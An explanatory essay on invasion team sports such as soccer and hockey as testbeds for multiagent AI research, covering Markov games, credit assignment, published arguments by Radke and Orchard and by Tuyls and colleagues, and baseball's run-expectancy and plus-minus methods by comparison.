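# Invasion team sports as testbeds for multiagent research

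## Invasion games, striking games and multiagent systems

Invasion games, such as soccer, ice hockey and basketball, are team sports in which players enter the opponents' territory to attack a goal or hoop and can interact anywhere on the playing surface. Striking games, such as baseball and cricket, consist of separate episodes that each begin with a delivery to a batter. A multiagent system is a set of decision-makers, or agents, whose outcomes depend on one another's actions. The agents may be people, robots or programs. Radke and Orchard (2023), in *Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics*, argue that invasion games suit research on such systems much as baseball suits statistics. Their argument uses terms from physical education and game theory that rarely appear together.

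### How physical education sorts games

The classification began as a tool for planning school lessons. Hopper and Bell recount in *Games classification system* that educators in the 1970s and 1980s grouped games so that teachers could offer a balanced selection. Educators also hoped that tactics would transfer, so that a child who learned to find space in basketball might reuse the idea in soccer.

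Radke and Orchard cite a 1983 conference paper by M. Ellis for their definition, though Ellis's labels were slightly different. According to Canan's *Repensando um modelo de classificação dos jogos esportivos* (2020), Ellis divided games into territory, court, field and target games, and another educator, Almond, called the territory group "invasion" games. Ellis split that group into games with a goal (soccer, basketball) and games with a line to cross (rugby, American football). Baseball and cricket are field games in this scheme.

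The University of Victoria's *Classification of Games* groups games by their physical layout (such as baseball's fan-shaped field), their skills, and the tactical problem that the rules set. Hopper and Bell list nearly the same skills for striking and territory games, since players in both run, stop, turn and guard. Batters and fielders send the ball away and receive it, but players in territory games also retain it by dribbling or carrying. A soccer player therefore has to decide at every moment whether to keep the ball or release it.

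Invasion and striking games differ most clearly in their tactical problem. In striking games, a batter tries to hit the ball where the fielders cannot get it. A baseball team at bat has no goal to protect until the sides change over. An invasion team tries to score in the opponents' area "while simultaneously protecting own goal", as Ribas, Hernández-Moreno and colleagues (2023) write in the table of categories in *How to understand sports and traditional games and how to apply it*.

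Ribas and colleagues also criticise the scheme for describing how the categories differ without stating the criteria that generate them. Canan describes a rival approach with explicit criteria, in which Hernández Moreno classifies sports by whether the two sides share a space and whether they take part simultaneously or in alternation. Soccer teams share a space and play simultaneously, while volleyball teams occupy separate spaces and alternate. These criteria are probably more useful for studying multiagent systems than the shape of the field, although Canan finds the resulting groups too broad because baseball and volleyball belong to the same one.

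None of these schemes sorts games by whether play is continuous. American football, for example, is a territory game, but play stops after every down. The following comparison is therefore only between soccer and baseball, and some of it would not apply to other games in their categories.

### One attack and one at-bat

Suppose a soccer midfielder has the ball near the halfway line and the winger is sprinting down the flank, but a defender is blocking the pass. The striker drifts toward the touchline, the defender follows, and the midfielder passes to the winger through the space the defender has left. The winger crosses and a teammate scores.

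All twenty-two players were acting throughout, and three of the attackers touched the ball. The striker never touched it, but the pass depended on the striker's run. The run was an off-ball action, which is a movement or positioning choice by a player without the ball. It worked because the defender decided to follow. If the defender had held position, the run would have achieved nothing and the pass would have been a mistake. The attack also had no natural starting point, and if the defender had intercepted the ball, the defending team would have been attacking a moment later.

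In a baseball at-bat, by contrast, the pitcher and catcher agree on a pitch, the pitcher throws it, and the batter swings or holds back. Then everyone resets for the next pitch. If the at-bat ends in a strikeout, a walk or a home run over the fence, the seven other fielders have done little or nothing.

If the batter puts the ball into play, several people act at once. The University of Victoria's *Highlights from Article* explains that batting players score by running between safe areas, provided that no fielder catches the ball on the fly and that the ball does not reach the safe area before them. A shortstop fields the ball, a first baseman moves to take the throw, and a runner on third base decides whether to run home. This requires coordination, so baseball is a multiagent system too, but play stops after a few seconds with the runners on known bases and a known number of outs.

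### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. In most models of soccer each player is an agent, though a modeller may treat a whole team as a single agent.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, in each situation. "Pass back when two opponents close in" and "shoot left six times in ten" are both parts of policies. The joint action is the list of every agent's action at one moment. A reward is a number that an agent receives as a result, such as +1 for a goal scored and −1 for a goal conceded. Each agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

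Partial observability means that agents see only part of the situation. A midfielder looking down at the ball may miss the winger's run, and a defender following the striker cannot watch the winger at the same time.

Agents coordinate when they fit their actions to one another, so that the value of each action depends on what the others do. For example, two attackers waiting for a cross do best if one runs to the near post and the other to the far post, so neither can tell which post is the right choice without knowing the other's choice.

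Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action or agent contributed to a shared result. When a team scores, all eleven players receive the same reward of +1, regardless of which players contributed to the goal or which of their actions in the preceding minute led to it. Assigning credit properly requires a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, such as whether the team would still have scored if the striker had stood still.

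### The Markov game

The Markov game, sometimes called a stochastic game, is the standard model that connects these terms. The mathematics is older than its use in AI. Littman proposed it in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) as the basis for training several agents by trial, error and reward. Earlier work had mostly used a model with one learning agent, in which all the others are part of the environment and never adapt.

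A Markov game has four parts. For a soccer possession they might look like this:

- A set of states, *S*. One state *s* holds the positions and velocities of the 22 players and the ball, who has the ball, the score and the time left.
- One action set per player, *A*₁ to *A*₂₂. Everyone can run in some direction at some speed, and the player on the ball can also pass, dribble or shoot.
- Transition probabilities, *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*₂₂). Given the current state and everyone's actions, these are the chances of each possible next state *s*′. A pass toward the winger may arrive seven times in ten if the defender leaves the lane and three times in ten if the defender stays.
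- One reward function per player, *R*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*₂₂). Each attacker gets +1 when the ball crosses the line, each defender gets −1, and at every other moment everyone gets 0.

Player *i* then tries to maximise the expected value of

*r*ᵢ(*t*) + *γ r*ᵢ(*t*+1) + *γ*² *r*ᵢ(*t*+2) + …

where *r*ᵢ(*t*) is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Littman notes that one can read *γ* as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

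The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action, not on how play got there. Whether it holds depends on what the modeller includes in the state. It fails badly if the state includes only positions, because a standing player and a sprinting player at the same spot will be in different places a second later. Adding velocities makes it more plausible, but the state would also have to include fatigue, or a defender's memory of the last time the striker tried the same run. A model of a single possession also needs a value for losing the ball, since the match continues afterwards.

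Littman's example was a tiny soccer game. Two players occupy a four-by-five grid, and on each turn both choose to move in one of four directions or stand still. The program carries out the two moves in random order. A player with the ball loses it by trying to enter the other's square and scores a point by carrying it into the correct goal. The game has 760 combinations of positions and possession, with 25 joint actions in each.

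Even here the best policy has to be random. A defender who can predict the attacker's move can block the attacker forever, so the attacker must choose unpredictably between standing still and stepping aside. Littman trained policies with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method that settles on one fixed action in each state, and then trained a challenger against each policy. The Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers. Policies trained with Littman's new method, which allows randomness, won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers.

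Littman acknowledged that his model, with only two opposing players, cannot be used to study cooperation, which is a large part of what makes real soccer interesting as a multiagent system.

The plain model also lets every agent see the complete state. To drop that assumption, theorists add an observation function for each agent, which gives the probability of each possible observation given the true state and the last joint action. Each agent's policy then depends on its history of observations. The resulting model is closer to a midfielder's situation but much harder to solve.

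### Opponents and teammates

A match between two teams is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Within a team, modellers usually give all the agents the same reward function. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this a team Markov game. A soccer match combines the two, so all eleven players on a side have the same reward *R*ᵢ, which is the negative of the opponents' reward.

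Because there are only two distinct rewards, researchers can treat each team as a single player whose action is the joint action of all its members. *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games* (2021) describes this step. Its appeal is that games with two opposed players are the best understood. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers widely accept the Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone) as a suitable solution for these games. Optimal play is less clearly defined when there are more players or the rewards are not strictly opposed.

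One problem with collapsing a team into a single agent is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. If each soccer player had only the five actions of Littman's grid game, a team of eleven would have about 49 million joint actions at every step.

The other drawback matters more for studying coordination. If the two attackers waiting for a cross each toss a coin to choose a post, they run to the same one half the time. If they always split the same way, they never clash, but the defenders soon learn who goes where. To be both well spread and unpredictable, they need a common signal, such as a glance or a shout. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "product policy" for a joint policy under which the agents act independently, like the two coin-tossers. A single imaginary player controlling both attackers can pick a good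 pair of runs without a signal, so a model that treats the team as one player assumes the coordination that the real players have to achieve.

Both reward assumptions are simplifications. A soccer league typically awards three points for a win and one to each side for a draw, so the contest is not zero-sum over a season, and two teams can sometimes both be content with a draw. Radke and Orchard point out that a player's incentives may diverge from the team's strategy. A striker paid a bonus for goals may shoot when a pass would be better for the team. Teammates in that position play a mixed-motive game, in which their interests only partly align.

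### One pass, recorded two ways

To connect this work to real matches, researchers need records of play, which come in two main forms. Event data log actions on the ball or puck. Tracking data record the positions of all the players and the ball over time. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Team Sports* (Gudmundsson and Horton, 2016) gives typical rates of 10 to 30 samples a second.

Take the midfielder's pass from the attack above, with invented numbers. The midfielder is player 8, the winger player 11, the striker player 9 and the defender player 15. Coordinates are in metres. In event data the pass is one line:

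```
31:07.2   pass   from 8 (52, 30)   to 11 (71, 18)   complete
```

In tracking data at 25 samples a second, the same pass begins like this, with the other players left out:

```
31:07.20   8 (52.0, 30.0)   9 (59.3, 22.6)   11 (60.4, 17.2)   15 (58.9, 24.0)   ball (52.3, 30.1)
31:07.24   8 (52.1, 30.0)   9 (59.3, 22.4)   11 (60.7, 17.2)   15 (58.9, 23.8)   ball (52.8, 29.8)
```

If the ball takes 1.4 seconds to arrive, the tracking data contains 35 lines with 23 locations each, or 805 locations in total. Radke and Orchard estimate that event data for a full match contains thousands of events, while tracking data contains millions of data points.

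The event line omits players 9 and 15, so an analyst with only the event log cannot credit the striker's run. The tracking lines contain the run, but they don't show whether the ball's movement was a pass or a clearance that happened to reach a teammate. Gudmundsson and Horton treat the two forms as complementary for similar reasons. In their example, rating a shot requires knowing how close the defenders were, which comes from tracking, while understanding a team's formation may require knowing which side had the ball, which comes from the event log.

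In Markov game terms, event data record one agent's action at a time and a small part of the state. Tracking data record most of the state, and an analyst can infer the running part of each player's actions from changes in position. Even combined, the two do not show what player 8 could see before passing or whether player 9 meant to draw the defender away.

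## The argument for invasion games as a research domain

In 2002 the Oakland Athletics began choosing baseball players by their statistics, and two decades later most baseball clubs employed analysts. Radke and Orchard expect a similar change in invasion games, but they think it will need a different science because statistics alone cannot capture so much interaction between players. Their thesis is that multiagent systems research "is to invasion games what statistics is to striking games".

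The thesis is that multiagent methods will help clubs, as statistics helped Oakland, and that sport will help multiagent research by providing a testbed, meaning a shared problem on which researchers can try out and compare methods. The baseball analogy supports only the claim about clubs, because Radke and Orchard describe how a club benefited from statistics but not how baseball advanced statistics. The claim about research therefore needs separate support.

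### The premises

Radke and Orchard state three premises in one sentence: invasion games are enclosed, structured and abundantly recorded. The rest of their paper argues for a fourth, that the problems coaches and managers face match open problems in multiagent research.

Play is enclosed because a fixed number of players (six a side in ice hockey, five in basketball, eleven in soccer) share a marked surface, and hardly anyone else affects what happens there. A researcher can so list every agent, which is rarely possible in a market or a city. Enclosure is a weaker assumption over a whole season, when players get injured and change clubs, and about half of Radke and Orchard's mapping concerns seasons.

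The structure comes from rules, which define success, and from positions, which divide the work. Mozgovoy, Preuss and Bidarra (2021), in *Team Sports for Game AI Benchmarking Revisited*, add that governing bodies change the rules when a dull tactic starts to win. In 1992, for example, soccer's authorities banned goalkeepers from handling their teammates' passes, a tactic used to waste time. Designers of artificial benchmarks have to find and close such loopholes themselves.

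Cameras and sensors record the matches in great detail, but most researchers cannot get the records, so the premise about records needs a qualification. Radke and Orchard wrote in 2023 that many sports datasets were free to download, but in *Simulating Tracking Data to Advance Sports Analytics Research*, Radke and Tilbury (2025) wrote that public access to tracking data remained limited.

Baseball is also enclosed, structured and abundantly recorded, so these three premises may show that a sport is convenient to study, but they give no reason to prefer invasion games for multiagent research. That reason has to come from the match between the problems in invasion games and those in multiagent research.

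### Coaching

Radke and Orchard arrange the problems along two axes, coaching within matches and management across seasons.

A coach has to decide who plays with whom. In multiagent research this is coalition formation, the problem of dividing agents into groups that work well together. Hockey forwards usually play in lines of three, and players change about once a minute. A coach with twelve forwards can split them into four lines in 15,400 ways, before considering the opponents. Existing algorithms usually look for the grouping that has the highest reward, is fairest or is most robust to failures. They typically assume that an agent's policy stays the same regardless of its partners, whereas hockey players adapt to their linemates. There may also be no single quantity to maximise, because a coach may want one line to score and another to stop the opponents from scoring.

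Coaches also need to know what each player contributes, which is the credit assignment problem. In the University of Waterloo's *Using data to better understand hockey performance* (2023), Radke recalls games as a defenseman in which he thought he had helped the team win but nothing showed up in the box score.

Cooperative game theory offers one approach. If *v*(*S*) is the value that a group *S* achieves, then player *i*'s marginal contribution to the group is

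*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)

The Shapley value averages this difference over every order in which the full team could assemble. In a simulator, a researcher can estimate *v* by rerunning the game without a player. A hockey analyst can observe *v* only for the groups a coach used, against the opponents those groups faced.

Radke and Orchard note that existing methods for estimating marginal contributions mostly work online, while the agents are still acting. Sport requires offline policy evaluation, which means judging a policy from records of past play. They also want models that consider whether two players would develop a better joint policy if they played together. The records contain no direct evidence about this if the two have never been on the ice together.

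The remaining coaching problem is predicting the opponents. Researchers have long worked on opponent modelling in RoboCup, the robot soccer competition, but Radke and Orchard want models that also account for individual match-ups, player availability and how much risk a team is taking. They expect progress here to benefit autonomous vehicles.

### Management

Managers begin by analysing the players they have. Experts can easily describe a player's style, but Radke and Orchard say that analysts cannot yet easily extract it from data. They compare the task to ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to identify what type of teammate it is working with, without having trained or agreed a plan with that teammate. A manager similarly has to work out what kind of forward a prospect will become.

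Managers then build a roster through drafts, trades and signings. A draft, in which clubs select from a pool of prospects, resembles a problem in game theory where agents with different preferences choose from a set of items. Unlike items, though, players improve or decline depending on their teammates. A club also has to cope with injuries, retirements and departures. Research on team formation already covers robustness to such losses, but Radke and Orchard say it would have to add contracts of different lengths and uncertainty about what each player will be worth.

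The last management problem is allocating salaries. Many leagues limit what a club can spend on them, so the club has to divide a fixed budget among players according to their contributions. Standard allocation problems have a known number of recipients, but a club does not know which players it will be paying in three years. Radke and Orchard also compare a salary negotiation to a donation game, in which each of two sides can accept a loss to benefit the other. This seems the loosest of their comparisons, since a hockey player can take an offer from another club, and they acknowledge that rival offers complicate the game. They knew of no earlier work that used sport to develop AI models of financial strategy.

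The axes affect each other, since a manager's signings determine which lines the coach can try, and results change what the manager needs. Radke and Orchard say that existing methods are inadequate at almost every point in the mapping. The mapping is therefore more a list of extensions that multiagent theory would need than of solutions clubs could already use.

### Football as a "microcosm"

Tuyls, Omidshafiei and colleagues, from the AI company DeepMind and Liverpool Football Club, had already made a related case in *Game Plan* (2020, published in a journal in 2021). They call football a "microcosm" for AI research, meaning that football analysts face many of AI's general problems, such as learning from real-world data and responding strategically to others, in a narrower and better controlled setting.

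They locate this microcosm where three fields meet. Statistical learning finds patterns in data, such as which passes tend to lead to goals. Game theory analyses decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Computer vision extracts positions, postures and events from video. Tuyls and colleagues expect most of the progress to come from combining them:

- With game theory and statistical learning, an analyst could learn how particular opponents play and then search for tactics against them.
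- With statistical learning and computer vision, a model could predict play directly from video, including cues such as posture that tracking data usually omit.
- With game theory and computer vision, a system could generate video of how a play might have gone, in which the players respond sensibly to one another.

A proposed automated video assistant coach would combine all three fields, using broadcast footage to advise coaches before, during and after matches.

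One argument for studying football is that the video, commentary, crowd noise and betting odds all concern the same match, so a researcher can use one to interpret another. Football also interests AI researchers because its rare rewards make learning difficult. Premier League matches in 2019/20 averaged 2.72 goals, so a model that learns only from goals gets very little feedback on thousands of actions. Tuyls and colleagues describe learning problems at three levels (scoring goals, winning matches and winning championships), with rewards that become rarer at each level.

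Tuyls and colleagues call football both "far less controllable" than other sports and "reasonably well-controlled". These statements are compatible, because the second compares football with work such as search and rescue. But their argument depends on football being controlled enough to study and uncontrolled enough to resemble the real world, and they offer no way to check whether it is both.

The two cases overlap on credit assignment and opponent modelling. Tuyls and colleagues concentrate on football and give perception a large role, while Radke and Orchard cover invasion games generally and include the player market. Neither case depends on the other. For example, football video could be excellent material for computer vision even if multiagent researchers learned nothing from it.

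### Why study human players rather than robots?

Researchers already had a soccer testbed in RoboCup, whose organisers want robots to beat the human World Cup winners by the middle of the century. Tuyls and colleagues distinguish their project from RoboCup partly by purpose, since RoboCup teams build players while football analysts try to understand and improve how people play.

Their other reasons concern human players. Human play is harder to simulate realistically and to evaluate systematically. It also depends on fatigue, injuries, psychological pressure, relationships between teammates and each player's willingness to put the team's plan first, few of which apply to robots. A researcher studying how people coordinate has to deal with all of these.

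Research on robot football and research on human football aren't completely separate. In AIhub's *What AI can do for football* (2021), Tuyls told Peter Stone, president of the RoboCup Federation, that each could use methods from the other. Vision algorithms from RoboCup could help locate human players, and robots could learn by imitating human play. In the early 2000s, Tuyls had thought that no platform was better for research on multiagent learning than RoboCup's two-dimensional simulator.

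Human teams are harder to experiment on than simulated ones, however. A researcher with simulated teams can replay the same attack a thousand times and change one player's policy. Tuyls and colleagues instead altered the path of the ball in a recorded play and had to use a model to predict how the defenders would react. No real defenders had faced the altered path, so the researchers had nothing to compare the prediction with.

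### Does resemblance imply transfer?

Neither paper tests the claim that sport advances multiagent research. Radke and Orchard's five-page paper contains no experiment and appeared in a conference track for "Blue Sky Ideas". Tuyls and colleagues report results, including an analysis of 12,399 penalty kicks, but they apply existing game theory and statistical learning to football. To test the claim, researchers would instead have to develop a method on match data and then show that it does better on some other multiagent problem than methods developed without sport.

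Without such a test, the argument relies on resemblance. Two problems can share a form and still need different solutions. An algorithm for choosing hockey lines might depend on forwards playing in threes for about a minute at a time, which would make it of little use for assigning robots in a warehouse.

The mapping also faces a dilemma. If a sports problem closely matches one that researchers can already solve, applying the solution may benefit clubs but adds little to multiagent research. If the match is loose, as Radke and Orchard often say it is, researchers need something new, and they can't know in advance whether the new part will be general or specific to hockey. This doesn't rule out sports as a testbed, since good testbeds are often just beyond what current methods can handle, but difficulty alone doesn't make a problem a good testbed.

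Most examples of transfer go from other domains into sport. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) presents a training method, influence shaping, developed mainly in a cooking game where agents share a kitchen. In a preliminary check covering only ten episodes, the researchers tried it in Google Research Football, a soccer simulator, with three attackers against three defenders and a goalkeeper. Agents trained with the method scored more goals than agents trained without it, and they spent 42.9% less time holding the ball without passing.

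Work on graphs that change over time may also have moved into sport from research on road traffic. Oberoi's doctoral thesis was on road traffic, and a later article by Oberoi and Del Mondo, cited in *A spatio-temporal graph-based model for team sports analysis* (2026), covers both urban road traffic and invasion sports. Even transfer into sport is incomplete. *A Survey of Deep Learning in Sports Applications* (2023) found that decision-making methods for sport often relied on simulation and called for work to bring them into practice.

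Researchers still only hope that methods developed for sport will transfer to other fields. *Advancing sports analytics through AI research* (Tuyls, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2021) says that techniques from football "might be applicable to broader domains". DeepMind (2024) named computer games, robotics and traffic coordination as areas that could benefit. Radke was still presenting the two axes in April 2026, in a talk titled *Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics* (Northwestern University, 2026). The abstract said he would show how multiagent research suits the problems of sport, which repeats the claim about clubs.

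Many of the people making these arguments have a stake in them. Radke worked for the Chicago Blackhawks, a professional hockey club, and he and Orchard thank six of its staff for comments, although public and university grants funded their paper. Four Liverpool employees co-wrote *Game Plan* with researchers from DeepMind, which had an interest in showing that its methods work outside the laboratory. Clubs have also invested in this kind of work. According to theScore's *How AI is impacting the way NHL teams do business* (2026), the Blackhawks' analytics department has nine people, two of them senior research scientists.

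None of this makes the argument wrong, and people inside clubs probably know better than anyone which problems coaches have. The more practical difficulty is that clubs keep their analyses secret, so outsiders might never learn whether a multiagent method helped a club win or failed.

### The best reply

One reply is that researchers must develop methods on hockey data before anyone can test whether those methods transfer to other problems, and that a paper like Radke and Orchard's is meant to persuade people to try. This is fair, but it only supports treating the thesis as a hypothesis.

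Radke gave a more specific reply in September 2025, in the University of Waterloo's *How AI is opening the playbook on sports analytics*. He said that the better researchers can model human behaviour in sport, "the more useful that is for AI research", and that better multiagent systems would in turn help people understand sport. On this view, AI research gains models of how people make decisions together under pressure. This is more plausible than expecting an algorithm for hockey lines to work in a warehouse, because many AI systems will have to act alongside people.

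Research on driving gives this reply some support. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a method that penalises simulated drivers for departing from recorded human driving. The survey calls this anchoring critical for reproducing realistic rather than optimal traffic. If agents that learn from reward alone don't behave like people, records of skilled human teamwork are useful.

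Radke and Tilbury responded to the scarcity of data by releasing a dataset of 3,000 matches, but these were played by artificial agents in Google Research Football. Radke told Imprint (*How AI is changing sports analytics*, 2025) that they made no claims about the realism of the games. Outsiders can use the dataset to practise on data in the right format, but they will be learning how those agents behave rather than human players.

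Players' decisions are also hard to infer from records of play. In Amii's *AI On Ice* (2025), Radke says that analysing invasion games is about measuring players' decisions rather than their execution. A failed pass could result from either, since the player may have chosen badly or may have chosen well and mishit the puck. AI researchers using a model that confuses the two would draw the wrong conclusions about how people decide.

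### Video games, card games and traffic

A testbed can seem to require a skill that agents can succeed without. One alternative to invasion games is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular test of cooperation under partial observability in which agents control units in a battle game. *SMACv2* (2022) reports that in many of the challenge's scenarios, a policy could win a fair share of games using only the elapsed time and nothing the units could see. It introduces a new version with varied scenarios that do require agents to observe. Researchers could not redesign the Premier League in this way if its records contained a similar shortcut.

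Mozgovoy and colleagues, who work at universities and declare no conflict of interest, prefer team sports to strategy video games as research testbeds. In a strategy game, a side that gets ahead tends to stay ahead, whereas most sports restart from a fairly neutral position, so one match contains many partly independent attempts. Sports also have no mining or building to distract from teamwork, and researchers can begin with two-player beach volleyball and work up to soccer. But they are writing about sports as video games, so their argument supports simulated soccer more than it supports learning from recorded human matches.

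Card games can isolate one part of coordination. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, 2019) proposes Hanabi, a purely cooperative game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Success depends heavily on working out what a teammate meant by a hint. When a soccer attack breaks down, the cause may be a misread teammate, a blocked view or a poor kick. Hanabi has no kicking and no opponents, so it is easier to tell when players have misread each other, but the game tests less of coordination than soccer does.

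Traffic is the most serious rival because it also involves real people and researchers can get the data. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) used a simulator containing 160,147 recorded traffic scenarios, with demonstrations nine seconds long. Driving researchers also face some of the same problems, including credit assignment, which the 2026 traffic survey lists among the main ones. A company that wants better autonomous vehicles, one of the beneficiaries Radke and Orchard mention, may reasonably ask why it should study hockey instead of traffic.

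Driving simulators have weaknesses too. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) warns that a single model controlling many vehicles in training often overfits to its own behavior. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) checks for this with cross-play, in which independently trained policies drive together. A player changing clubs is a rough equivalent in sport, but the new partnerships are far from random because clubs choose whom they sign.

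Traffic also lacks teams. Drivers want to avoid collisions, but they usually have no shared goal, have never practised together and face no opponents trying to predict and exploit what they do. A nine-second scene of strangers merging at a junction therefore cannot show how teammates, such as two forwards who have played together for three seasons, learn to anticipate each other, or how a defender who has studied them responds.

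## Why baseball is easier to analyse with statistics

Radke and Orchard say that baseball suits statistics because play is episodic and repetitive, which makes data fairly easy to collect. Easy collection is probably a smaller advantage than the structure of the game, since cameras now track soccer and hockey players too. The rules leave only a few possible situations between plays, so an analyst can look up what teams usually went on to do from each one. Batters also take turns, which makes it much easier to tell who caused a change in the situation.

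### Twenty-four states

A baseball team bats until three of its players are out, which ends the half-inning. Before each plate appearance (one batter's turn), each of the three bases is either empty or occupied, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements of runners. There can be zero, one or two outs, which makes 8 × 3 = 24 states. The third out leads to one more state, the end of the half-inning, in which no more runs can score.

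Run expectancy is the average number of runs that teams score between a given state and the end of the half-inning. Marchi, in *Value of Plays Using Run Expectancy*, calculates it from play-by-play records of the 2016 major-league season:

| Runners on | 0 outs | 1 out | 2 outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No base | 0.498 | 0.268 | 0.106 |
| First | 0.858 | 0.512 | 0.220 |
| Second | 1.13 | 0.673 | 0.312 |
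| Third | 1.35 | 0.937 | 0.372 |
| First and second | 1.44 | 0.921 | 0.414 |
| First and third | 1.72 | 1.20 | 0.478 |
| Second and third | 1.93 | 1.36 | 0.548 |
| All three | 2.11 | 1.54 | 0.695 |

The value of a play is the change in run expectancy plus any runs that scored:

run value = expectancy of new state − expectancy of old state + runs scored

Suppose a runner is on first with one out, a state worth 0.512 runs. The batter hits a double, the runner scores, and the batter stops at second base. The new state is worth 0.673 runs, so the double was worth 0.673 − 0.512 + 1 = 1.161 runs. If the batter had struck out instead, the runner would still be on first but with two outs, a state worth 0.220 runs, so the play would have been worth 0.220 − 0.512 = −0.292 runs.

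Marchi credits the method to a researcher named Lindsey, who published it in 1963 using data his father had collected. In modern terms, as Powers (2024), in *Run Expectancy*, sets out, the half-inning is a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The expected runs *v*(*s*) from state *s* satisfy

*v*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*s*, *s*′) [*r*(*s*, *s*′) + *v*(*s*′)]

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s*′, *p* is the probability of moving there and *r* is the number of runs that score on the way. Unless the play ends the half-inning, an analyst can even work out *r* from the two states. Add up the runners and outs before the play, add one for the batter, and subtract the runners and outs afterwards. Anyone missing has scored. For the double above, that gives (1 + 1 + 1) − (1 + 1) = 1.

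Unlike the Markov game, this chain contains no actions or policies. Its probabilities already reflect the decisions of pitchers, batters and fielders, so the table describes average players making their usual choices. Major League Baseball's *Game Strategy Explorer*, on Baseball Savant, gives 1.63 expected runs with the bases loaded and one out, regardless of who is pitching or batting.

These averages are also stable over time. FanGraphs' *The Run Expectancy Matrix, Reloaded for the 2020s* (2025) finds that no state's value changed by more than 0.09 runs between 2015–19 and 2021–24. Over a longer period, strikeouts rose from 16.8% of plate appearances in 2000–04 to 22.7% in 2021–24, yet the expected runs at the start of a half-inning fell only from 0.55 to 0.50. Analysts can therefore pool data from several seasons.

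### From plays to players

Analysts calculate linear weights by averaging the run value of each type of event, such as a single or a double, over a season. In the 2012 figures from the analysis site Baseball Prospectus, a single was worth 0.443 runs, a double 0.723, a triple 1.008 and a home run 1.398, while an out was worth about −0.25 runs. The traditional batting average counts all four types of hit equally. Slugging percentage, another old statistic, counts a home run as four singles, although by these weights it is worth only about three.

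Home runs are worth little more than one run on average because batters hit most of them with nobody on base. In 2016, about 60% came with the bases empty, and each of those was worth exactly one run. A home run with the bases loaded and two outs was worth 3.41 runs.

Analysts can turn run values into a player's total in two ways. One is to add up the actual value of every play. Marchi uses this method to credit Houston hitter José Altuve with 34.7 runs over 717 plate appearances in 2016. The best hitter that year, Mike Trout, produced 66.4. The other way is to count a player's singles, doubles and so on, and multiply each count by its linear weight.

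The totals differ because the first method accounts for the situation. In Marchi's table, a walk with two outs is worth 1 run if the bases are loaded and 0.114 if they are empty. Linear weights give both walks the same value, which is fairer to a batter who rarely comes up with runners on base. Baseball Prospectus estimates that ignoring the situation puts a full-time hitter's total off by about six runs. That is small compared with the 61.7 runs above average it gives Trout for 2012, but larger than the gap between many good hitters.

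Valuations like these can change which players a club wants. In 2002 the Oakland Athletics won 103 games with one of the smallest payrolls in the major leagues. Their general manager, Billy Beane, had looked for players who reached base often, including by walking, because other clubs undervalued that skill. Michael Lewis told the story in *Moneyball*, the book that gave the approach its name.

Baseball analysts still have to decide who gets the credit, and they largely do so by convention. According to Baseball Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats*, the batter and the pitcher get all of it, with some exceptions. The result can be badly wrong for a single play. The most valuable single of 2016 came with the bases loaded and two outs, when the center fielder's error let all three runners score and the batter reach third. The batter gets 2.68 runs for a hit that would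 normally have been worth much less. Such accidents mostly cancel out across 700 plate appearances.

### Why the method fails in soccer

A run-expectancy table works because the same states recur. Batters hit 27,539 singles in 2016, and even the rarest starting state for a single, a runner on third with no outs, had 71, which is enough to take an average.

The same arrangement of players almost never recurs in soccer. Even if an analyst divided the pitch into only ten zones and recorded which zone each of the 22 players was in, there would be 10²² possible arrangements, before counting the ball or anyone's speed. Analysts can fit models that estimate the value of a situation from similar ones, as research on action values in soccer and hockey does, but the estimates depend on which situations the model treats as similar.

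Soccer scores also provide less information. Tuyls and colleagues note that in a high-scoring sport such as basketball, analysts can get a reasonable answer by looking only at actions that lead directly to points. Doing the same in soccer leaves out nearly everything except shots and saves.

Even a perfect table of soccer states would not show how to divide credit among players. Suppose the striker's decoy run and the midfielder's pass together raise the attacking team's chance of scoring from 2% to 6%. The table would show the gain of four percentage points, but not how to divide it between the two players or how much to blame the defender who followed the run. Baseball's convention of crediting the batter and pitcher has no obvious equivalent in soccer.

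### Plus-minus

One way around this is to ignore what players do and record only who is playing when the score changes. A basketball player's plus-minus is the number of points the team scores while that player is on the court, minus the points it concedes. The hockey version counts goals and leaves out those scored on a power play, when the other side is short of players.

Plus-minus can capture contributions that other statistics miss. *Prior shared success predicts victory in team competitions* (Mukherjee, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes the "Shane Battier effect", named after an NBA player whose own points, assists and rebounds were unremarkable. When he was on the court, his teammates' statistics were much better, and his opponents' were worse, than when he was on the bench.

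The obvious weakness is that a mediocre player who shares the court with four excellent ones will have an excellent plus-minus. Adjusted plus-minus tries to correct for this with a regression. Analysts divide matches into stints, which are continuous stretches of play, starting a new one at every substitution so that the same players are on the court throughout. For each stint *i* they fit

*y*ᵢ = *α* + Σ *β*ⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ + *ε*ᵢ

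Here *y*ᵢ is the home team's scoring margin, expressed at a standard rate such as points per 48 minutes. The variable *x*ᵢⱼ is +1 if player *j* is on the court for the home team, −1 if for the away team, and 0 if on the bench. The constant *α* is home advantage, and *ε*ᵢ is the variation the model does not explain. The coefficient *β*ⱼ is the estimated effect of replacing an average player with player *j*, with all other players unchanged. Longer stints usually get more weight.

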